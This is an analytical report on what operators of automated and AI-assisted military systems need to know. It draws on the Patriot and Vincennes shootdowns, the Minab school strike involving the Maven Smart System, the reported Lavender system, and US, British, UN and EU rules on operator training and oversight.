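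Crew turnover made matters worse. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that operators need several years of full-time work to become even moderately skilled, but that the Army's personnel system makes it hard to keep them in one position that long. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before Patriot fires. This gives commanders the second look they had wanted without the trap that caught the tactical director. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query a classification. But as of 2017, the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script. Hawley's team had also demonstrated a course built around repeated practice on difficult cases.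 Units got the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important.

Commanders overcorrected after the F/A-18 was shot down. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission first. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. He also warns that a large attack could overwhelm operators who insist on approving every step, so teaching them to distrust the system in general would be dangerous too.

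Hawley doubts that better knowledge is enough. He has come to think that people are very poor at supervising a machine that rarely requires them to act, because they cannot stay alert for long or keep track of a situation they are not controlling. He calls it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system. If he is right, crews could pass every test on Patriot's limits and still fail to notice when they needed that knowledge. A design such as Weapon Safe helps because it requires an operator to take part in each decision, although she can still approve a launch without thinking.

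Hawley's views are credible because he warned the Army of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. An officer who investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. However, Hawley says that specialists in his field can predict only the kinds of errors people will make with an automated system, not when or how often they will make them.

### The USS Vincennes

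On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter. *Vincennes* was one of the first ships with Aegis, an air defence system that can do many of the same things as Patriot, including firing without a human command.

CSET reports that, according to an analysis of the incident, Aegis worked correctly. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but crew members reported a military aircraft descending, as an attacker might. They read the altitude as a number on a small screen and had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

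By CSET's account, the crew did not seem to recognise the correct altitude that Aegis showed. CSET describes this as a bias against the automation, but failing to recognise information is different from distrusting it, so the case does not quite fit underreliance. It was not overreliance either, because accepting what Aegis showed would have given the crew good reason to hold their fire.

Suppose the image recogniser from earlier sections correctly labels a vehicle "civilian" and a tired operator reads "military". She needs to be able to read the screen correctly under stress, and to look again before she acts. A list of the cases where the recogniser fails would not help her, because here it was right. If her commander hears only her report, he may think he is relying on the recogniser when he is relying on her reading of the screen.

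The *Vincennes* crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were already fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* the year before. People who expect an enemy may see one in an ambiguous report, but we cannot tell from the accident how much this expectation contributed.

### Two approaches to similar machines

CSET compares Patriot and Aegis because the two systems have similar capabilities but the Army and Navy operate them differently. Both can identify an object automatically, recommend that an operator engage it, or engage it themselves unless someone intervenes.

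| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred decision-maker | The system (automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance) | The crew |
| Who identifies an object | The operator or the system | Several qualified sailors can do it by hand, even in an automatic mode |
| What training emphasised | Quick reactions and trust in the system | Possible equipment failures and the crew's responsibility |
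| What went wrong | Patriot gave wrong output and crews acted on it | The crew did not use correct output |

CSET concludes that an organisation's rules and training can create a bias towards the system or towards the person, and that neither approach prevents all accidents. The Patriot case shows that keeping a person in the process is not enough to prevent them. According to CSET, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and an operator confirmed the engagement.

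The contrast is less clear than the table suggests. CSET's evidence of the Navy's scepticism includes a training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so the manual cannot show what that crew had learned. It warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and tells crews to get more aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", which is what the Patriot crew concluded from the Tornado's silence.

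The comparison also cannot show which approach is safer. The accidents happened 15 years apart, one on a ship already in battle and the others among land units defending against missiles. CSET describes both systems as widely successful apart from their notable disasters. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each approach had led crews to hold fire correctly, which accident reports do not record.

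### Collision avoidance on the F-16

F-16 fighter pilots have had an easier system to learn. The US Air Force began installing automatic ground collision avoidance in these aircraft in 2014. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash and the pilot has not reacted by the last safe moment, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It is especially useful when a pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn. In 2016, it saved a student and his aircraft after this happened to him over Arizona.

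Most of the features that made Patriot hard to learn matter less here. An enemy cannot change the terrain to confuse the software. A pilot who is awake notices an unnecessary pull-up immediately, whereas a Patriot crew may never learn what it fired at. Saves are rare for any one pilot, but word of them spreads, so a new pilot can learn from others' experience.

But pilots cannot learn from success stories where a system will fail. A save is good evidence that the software can act in time, but not that its terrain map is correct everywhere. The Army's trust in Patriot also grew from apparent successes, in 1991, and became excessive.

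### What a few accidents can establish

Air defence accidents are rare, so researchers keep studying the same ones. The case studies in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on the role of human operators in air defence, are Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

A single accident can show that a kind of failure is possible. A fully trained crew, following its rules, fired on the friendly Tornado because of a wrong classification. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner while its own system showed correct data. We therefore can't assume that a human operator will catch a system's errors, or that accurate output will lead to a correct decision.

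A few accidents are much less useful for estimating how often such errors happen. Even if the 11 Patriot engagements had been a random sample from a long series under the same conditions, two mistakes would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The conditions also changed, because units altered their procedures after the first shootdown, and that change contributed to the second.

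Accidents also rarely have one cause. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training, the missing codes and the aircraft's own faulty IFF. It found that a reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented the engagement, whatever the crew believed about Patriot. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software, and uses the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as evidence. These explanations are compatible, but we cannot tell from the accidents how much each factor contributed. Enemy deception caused none of the shootdowns described here, so they are weak evidence of how crews would cope with an opponent who fed their systems false inputs.

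Exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios that include surprises, according to Hawley's 2007 report. An instructor could show hundreds of crews a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder and count how many fire. Half the crews could first learn how Patriot misclassifies such aircraft. The exercise should also include enemy missiles for the crews to stop, because otherwise a crew that never fires would get a perfect score.

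## AI-assisted targeting and intelligence in current wars

The Patriot crews had about a minute to judge one approaching object. Armed forces now also use AI at an earlier stage, to help staff choose what to attack, and those staff may have to judge hundreds of proposed targets in a few days. The most closely reported failure of such a process happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, when a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

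Reported death tolls for the Minab school strike differ. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. In early April, Minab's general prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, in an article that The Straits Times also published as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

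President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran was responsible but offered no evidence, ProPublica reported. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that investigators had found the United States responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By mid-October, the administration had still not admitted responsibility, according to DeCamp.

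### What the Maven Smart System does

US staff planned the opening strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how a user gets from a picture to a strike:

1. The software collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. At US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024.
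2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and video, and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. The user selects a target. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel.
5. The user chooses one and orders the strike.
6. She watches the result on the same screen.

Staff also use language models in the system to ask questions in ordinary English, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. At the start of the war, the system used Anthropic's Claude for this work.

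The first three steps describe how the system finds something new, such as a vehicle. A known building is usually added another way. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the Minab compound was probably a "deliberate" target, one that staff had put on a list long before the war. The US has compiled this list over decades, and Centcom maintains it. Maven's image recognition may therefore not have been needed to identify the building.

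Albergotti writes that the software cuts hours or days of planning to minutes, and CSIS reports that the US used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, those figures mean that a target that took 100 minutes got three minutes of analysis. If software does all the gathering, staff can spend the full 100 minutes analysing that target, or spend three minutes on it and move on to 32 more. The number of strikes on the first day suggests that much of the time saved went into striking more targets.

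CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour. Its best evidence is a series of exercises in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exercises are good evidence of efficiency, but they don't show that an old record of a building in another country is still accurate.

### How a school stayed on the target list

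Most of what the public knows about the error comes from officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express summarises their account. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images showed changes going back almost a decade, including walls between the school and the base, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The target database still listed the site as military.

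An analyst had noticed some of the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

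The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls were probably already standing. Newer images would have made the school more obvious, but someone who looked closely at the old ones might also have recognized it.

Several checks could still have caught the mistake.

| Check | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
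| Earlier reviews of the building | There were several, but nobody updated the database |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | Unclear whether Centcom used it |
| Human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Normal practice, but unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images |
| Centcom's civilian-harm team | Cut from ten people to one, and did not review the site |
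| Lawyers and commanders | Confidence that the site was military remained high |

A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. But negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and officials told Bloomberg that staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

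Several reviews protect against an error only if the reviewers have different information. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing that a site is no longer military. If their chances are independent, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If all five read only the same database entry, the reviews after the first add little or no protection. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have made a similar mistake with the missing IFF reply.

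Staff with little time could have found more errors by choosing which targets to check. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 targets have not been confirmed for five years, and that 5% of those are wrongly listed, compared with 0.5% of the other 900. The list contains about 9.5 errors. If staff have time for 100 thorough checks, they will find about one error by choosing targets at random and about five by checking the old entries. To choose this way, they need to see how old each entry is and know that nothing else in the process has already checked it.

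### What staff expected Maven to catch

Bloomberg reported that some military personnel expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind a target. According to The New Indian Express, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both statements can be true. If they are, each side thought that checking the intelligence was the other's job, and some users did not know what the system does not check, which is one of the most basic things an operator needs to know. A table of error rates would not have shown them this, because Maven could have recognised every tank in Iran correctly and still passed on a false entry about a building.

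Maven shows many sources on one map, and a user may assume that it has also compared them. The map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. A reviewer who saw no blue outline at Minab could have concluded that the system had checked for a school and found none, when it may only have had no record of one. That would be automation bias, though no published account says that any reviewer reasoned this way.

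The accounts also don't specify how many people held the expectation, whether they were the ones who handled the Minab target, or what they had been taught in training. Someone who approved a target that turned out to be a school has a reason to say afterwards that the software should have caught the error, and Palantir has a reason to define its job narrowly. A manual or training slides from before the strike would be better evidence than either side's account, because they would show what Palantir and the military had told users to expect.

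The expectation that Maven checked for old intelligence also matters only if it changed what people did. A reviewer who held it might have skipped a search she would otherwise have made. But a colleague who knew that Maven didn't check might also have skipped the search, because she had no time or felt sure of the classification. A better understanding of Maven would have helped the first reviewer but not the second.

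### The case that people and old data were at fault

Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. They say analysts missed changes in satellite pictures and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can read far more than a human team. An internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

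Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven and then became the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

This view explains the origin of the error well. The false classification was older than the analyst's 2019 note, which did not get through because two pieces of ordinary software were not connected. Time alone might not have corrected the classification, since people had reviewed the building more than once without updating its entry. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

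The view is less convincing as an argument that AI played no part. A system can process more information than a person only if somebody connects it to the right sources, and one that started from the target database would have repeated the database's mistake. Albergotti's article appeared on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

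Speed connects the two explanations, because an old record harms nobody until someone acts on it, and Maven helped staff act on more than 1,000 records in a day. If one record in 500 is dangerously wrong, a staff that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every five days, and may discover the error before the next one. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about two on the first day. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House said US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Albergotti himself warns that automation could produce deadly errors at scale, and that human reviewers may give in to pressure to approve targets they have not had time to examine.

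### What the leaks can support

The inquiry began in March. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike but that the Pentagon had not released the results. In mid-October, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months, and that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it until at least after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

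The elections passed without a public explanation of the strike. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes had still not been stated. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, though this would not necessarily make the report public.

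The leaks are better evidence for some parts of the story than for others. Anyone with commercial satellite pictures can check when the walls went up without trusting an unnamed official. The 2019 note is harder to check, but the claim is specific, and the Pentagon could easily refute it by publishing the record. The phrase "over-reliance on AI" is much vaguer. It could mean that reviewers accepted Maven's ranking of targets without question, that they expected Maven to catch old intelligence, or that commanders planned more strikes than their staff could check because the software made it possible. Each would call for a different remedy, and only the first two concern what operators understood.

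Agreement between news reports can also mislead. The Decoder attributes its account to the Los Angeles Times, but also mentions that the agency in charge of the database had replied to questions from Bloomberg. The newspaper may therefore have carried Bloomberg's reporting, in which case the two accounts of the 2019 note share one source. The officials who talked may also have had their own motives, such as protecting their part of the organisation. A full report would show what the investigators asked, which witnesses disagreed and what evidence supported each finding.

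### What Palantir changed

Bloomberg reported that, after the strike, Palantir developed new functions for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that could disqualify it, or for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some targeting experts want software to go further by automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and passing anything odd to a person. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company as now focusing on civilian protection.

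The new functions do not prove that the old software was defective, because a company can add a safeguard against somebody else's mistake. But staff who expected Maven to check its own data are now partly right, and they need to know which sources the new check searches. If it cannot access the tool that held the 2019 note, it could miss the next such note too.

Operators also need to know how often an automatic check fails, because if they trust it, it may replace a check they used to make themselves. Suppose a list contains ten wrong targets and human reviewers find half of them, leaving five. If a new automatic check finds eight, two remain, and reviewers who still find half of those leave one. If the reviewers stop looking, two remain, which is still better than five. But if the automatic check finds only four and the reviewers stop looking, six remain, one more than before the check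 was added. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published figures that would show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

### How well Maven recognises objects

The only widely cited figures for Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times summarises them:

| | Share of objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Human analysts | 84% |
| Maven, overall | about 60% |
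| Maven, in bad weather or poor visibility | below 30% |

Under the acceptance rule, an analyst with time to examine a picture herself should not substitute Maven's label for her own judgement. Maven's overall figure of 60% also averages over different conditions, like the image recogniser's 90% in earlier sections. If bad conditions affected a fifth of the pictures and Maven got 30% of those right, it would have to get 67.5% right in good conditions to average 60%. An analyst can see cloud or snow for herself, so she could easily apply this limit. But the summary gives no figure for human analysts in bad weather, and they may do much worse too, so these numbers don't show whether the gap between people and software widens.

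A system that is less accurate than a person can still be useful if no person would otherwise look. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear in footage that nobody has time to watch. Software that finds 600 of them helps analysts, as long as they check each detection and do not assume that the rest of the footage is empty.

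The amount of work this takes depends on the number of false detections, which cannot be calculated from the 60% figure. If the software marks 600 real vehicles and 400 rocks, analysts can clear the rocks in an afternoon. If it marks 600 real vehicles and 60,000 rocks, it hardly helps them.

The figures are also old. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. It says this while discussing how few people can run a targeting cell, and it gives no new recognition rate. Image recognition in general has improved, so an analyst who still assumes 60% may be underrating the current models, but she cannot tell by how much without a newer figure for the conditions she works in.

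Recognition rates alone do not show whether strikes hit the right people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, analysed early US use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction, with no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. This finding gives reason to question claims that AI makes targeting more precise. It does not establish that AI caused the increase, because commanders can also change how often, where and under what rules they strike when they adopt new software.

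### Lavender

The facts about Israel's use of AI in Gaza are more sharply disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about software that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

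According to Abraham, officers had checked a sample of several hundred entries on the list by hand and found that about 90% were right. His sources said the army then let officers treat the list much like an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women fighters.

The army denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

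Part of the disagreement is about wording, since the same software could combine several sources, rank people by score and store the result in a database. The claims about what analysts did are harder to reconcile. The army described what its rules require, and Abraham's sources described what officers did during some weeks of the war, so both could be accurate if officers were not following the rules.

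If the sources are right, the problem with Lavender differed from the one at Minab because the officers knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten, and their superiors had decided to accept that. Applied to 37,000 people, that error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. The reported 20-second check could catch few of them. It would catch a woman wrongly marked as a militant, but Abraham's sources said that the system also confused militants with police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name. Most of those people would be men, so the check would miss them.

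The 90% figure may not have stayed accurate either. One source said the number of people on the list changed with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Suppose a list of 30,000 names is 90% accurate, and the army then lowers the required score and adds 10,000 names, of which 60% belong to militants. The list now contains 7,000 mistakes instead of 3,000 and is 82.5% accurate. An officer who receives one of the new names and still relies on the 90% figure will think the chance of a mistake is one in ten, when it is four in ten.

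The army could settle much of this by releasing its records, which would show how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected.

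## What law and military doctrine require operators to know

The law of war affects what an operator must know, though it hardly mentions software. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. If a planner leaves part of the verification to software, she needs to know which part. A reviewer who wrongly believed that Maven compared old records with new images could have skipped a feasible check without realising it.

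Rules written for AI and autonomous weapons are more specific. They differ in what knowledge they require, who must have it and whether anyone has to test it.

### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The most detailed text is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Four of its requirements concern what people know.

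| Requirement | Who is responsible | When |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that operators have had training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics | The military service or defence agency | No date set |
| Provide and review training so that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and its limitations, including under enemy action | The service or agency | Periodically |
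| Verify that training and interfaces "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement | Three senior officials | Before the weapon enters service |
| Verify that operators and commanders have adequate training and use it to understand the system's limitations | The same officials | Before the weapon enters service |

The directive requires operators to understand a system's limitations in realistic conditions, which is close to what they need to know under the acceptance rule. The requirement also covers commanders, which matters because the order that led a Patriot unit to destroy the F/A-18 came from battalion headquarters.

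The directive is weaker on testing, with no required exam or pass mark. Certifying an operator's training shows that she took a course, but not that she can predict where the system will fail. "Demonstrated" is a stronger word, but it could mean either that observers watched ordinary crews and counted how many of the system's known errors they caught, or that one good crew completed a scripted exercise.

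The senior officials also review only some weapons. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or ships against very fast or very large attacks. Patriot and Aegis probably qualify for these exemptions, although they were involved in the best-known accidents. The services must still train and certify the crews of exempt weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

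Maven is harder to classify. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it defines an operator as someone who operates "a platform or weapon system". An analyst who checks Maven's labels arguably operates neither. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to operators and rank them. Maven does much of this, so its classification depends on whether Maven and the weapons it recommends count as one system. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, treating the "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition and changes to doctrine and training.

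The directive requires the interface to show the operator clearly which actions she has to perform and which the system will perform. With such an interface in 2003, the tactical director might have realised that moving a launcher to "ready" would fire a missile.

The rules cover updates less thoroughly. If a change is large enough to need a new senior review, the officials must verify the training again. For smaller changes, the services must test the software, but no provision expressly requires them to tell operators what changed. Yet an update can make an operator's correct mental model of the system wrong.

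### A revision with a deadline

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. CSIS reports a 90-day deadline, which fell on 3 September, and a yearly review afterwards. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and there was no public report of a new text by early December.

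In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego raised the concern that a hasty revision could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to use their own judgement (Gallego, 2026). He asked six questions, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire, even in cases that begin with a recommendation from a decision support system, but none was about what operators would learn.

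Congress could put such requirements into law, and the Pentagon could not then change them by itself. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets, in a document it has not released. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that officials approved in April 2026. A person now initiates each action, but the chapter describes future systems in which AI would initiate actions and a person would monitor them. It says "unambiguous ethical guidelines" are needed but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

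An operator who monitors an AI system needs to know more than one who approves its actions. The approver sees every case because the system can't act without her approval, but the monitor has to notice which cases need her attention. Hawley thinks people do this very poorly, and the monitor can do it only if she knows what a doubtful case looks like.

### The "traceable" principle

Directive 3000.09 incorporates five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One of them, "traceable", requires "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding" of an AI system's technology, development and operation. The principle does not specify who is relevant or how much understanding is appropriate.

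The Pentagon's 2024 guide to testing human-system integration is more helpful because it calls for mental models suited to each role. For the image recogniser, a technician might need to know why the camera performs badly in the dark. The operator needs to know not to accept its labels on night pictures, and her commander needs to know that night operations will require more analysts.

The 2023 directive still applied the principle to AI in weapons. The principle has less practical force for the rest of the Pentagon's AI. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI that grew out of the principles. Alissa Czyz directed a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. She said the memo signals what should happen but is not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*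 (2026).

The review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, came out in October 2026. GAO surveyed officials about ten of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported. According to KJZZ, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. GAO selected the ten cases, and some were at an early stage, so the results may not be typical. But if nobody monitors a deployed system, its operators have no reliable way to learn that its error rate has changed.

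Few people are available to close these gaps. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 actions in its plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In 2025 Hegseth ordered civilian posts in the office that oversees operational testing cut from 126 to 30, though staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Testers measure the error rates that operators' training should include, so cuts to testing can also affect what operators are able to learn.

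The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 declares that "speed wins" and requires monthly reports on how quickly its priority projects deploy, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). GAO sees responsible use as compatible with speed, because troops will adopt AI faster if they have good reason to be confident in it. The June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to develop standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Standard tests could make systems easier to compare, but operators will benefit only if someone shows them the results.

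### British, UN and European texts

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from 2024, covers AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice. It puts into practice a set of principles from 2022, one of which says that relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in the means for them to do so. "Appropriately" is as vague here as in the American principle, but the British one gives designers part of the responsibility.

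Governments have also negotiated over autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In a 2023 report, they agreed that states should, when necessary, limit what types of target a weapon attacks and how long, where and on what scale it operates, and give operators "appropriate training and instructions". Later drafts of a possible agreement call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither phrase specifies what an operator must know or how to check that she knows it.

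The European Union's AI Act describes the necessary knowledge in more detail. Under Article 13, the maker of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. These instructions would resemble a model card. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and in 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

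Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article requires an exam.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The reviews before the Minab strike suggest that a second check adds little if both people look at the same evidence.

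If a rule like Article 13 had applied to Maven, Palantir would have had to state in writing the software's purpose and the limits of its performance. That might have revealed, before the strike, that Palantir and some military users had different ideas about who checked for outdated intelligence.

### Advice to commanders

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), also published as a CSET report, suggests that commanders ask whether a system has a clear scope, whether its data support its conclusions, and what the system and its operators can do together.

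A tool that calculates what a sniper could see from a given spot has a clear scope. But some demonstrations of language models present something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to a drone. Probasco and colleagues worry that a conversational interface encourages operators to think of the software as a human companion and to use it for tasks that nobody has tested. Even a tool with a clear scope may not work well in a new place, such as when a model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston is used in Germany.

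Their question about data helps separate good forecasts from bad ones. Weather forecasters have enormous numbers of measurements and understand the physics. Someone predicting uprisings has at most a few hundred past cases and cannot observe people's intentions directly. Data on a commander's own forces can also be misleading, because units with poor communications may not report their positions while one busy sensor floods the system with reports about a single area.

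More data cannot remove all uncertainty, a point Pfaff made about enemy intent. For example, after thousands of flips you can be almost sure that a coin is fair, but you still can't predict the next flip.

Probasco and colleagues also recommend careful wording. A system could display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second version lets the operator ask whether the present case resembles the past ones. She should also ask how many past cases there were. If unrest followed in nine out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to almost 100%.

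They advise commanders to set conditions for using a system and to withdraw it when circumstances change. Operators should study the system and practise with it, and those involved in lethal decisions could take an exam suited to their role. Commanders should also certify whole units and keep recertifying them, because the conditions in which a system works keep changing. Each unit would have an AI safety officer, who would record errors and harm so that other users could learn from them.

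Unlike the directive's certificate of training, an exam would test whether an operator had learned the system's limits. Certifying the unit could reveal problems that individual exams would miss, such as two teams each assuming the other has checked the age of a target record.

### What certification exists

Little public information exists on how armed forces certify the operators of AI systems. Probasco and colleagues name one early programme, GEOINT Responsible AI Training, at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. They learned of it through personal correspondence and give no results on how well its graduates recognise errors.

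*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is setting up the command and that its planners aimed to give the services directions on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026. A career field could keep people working with similar systems for years, which might reduce the turnover that Hawley blamed for Patriot crews' lack of expertise. But the Pentagon has yet to carry out an earlier GAO recommendation to assign responsibility and set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

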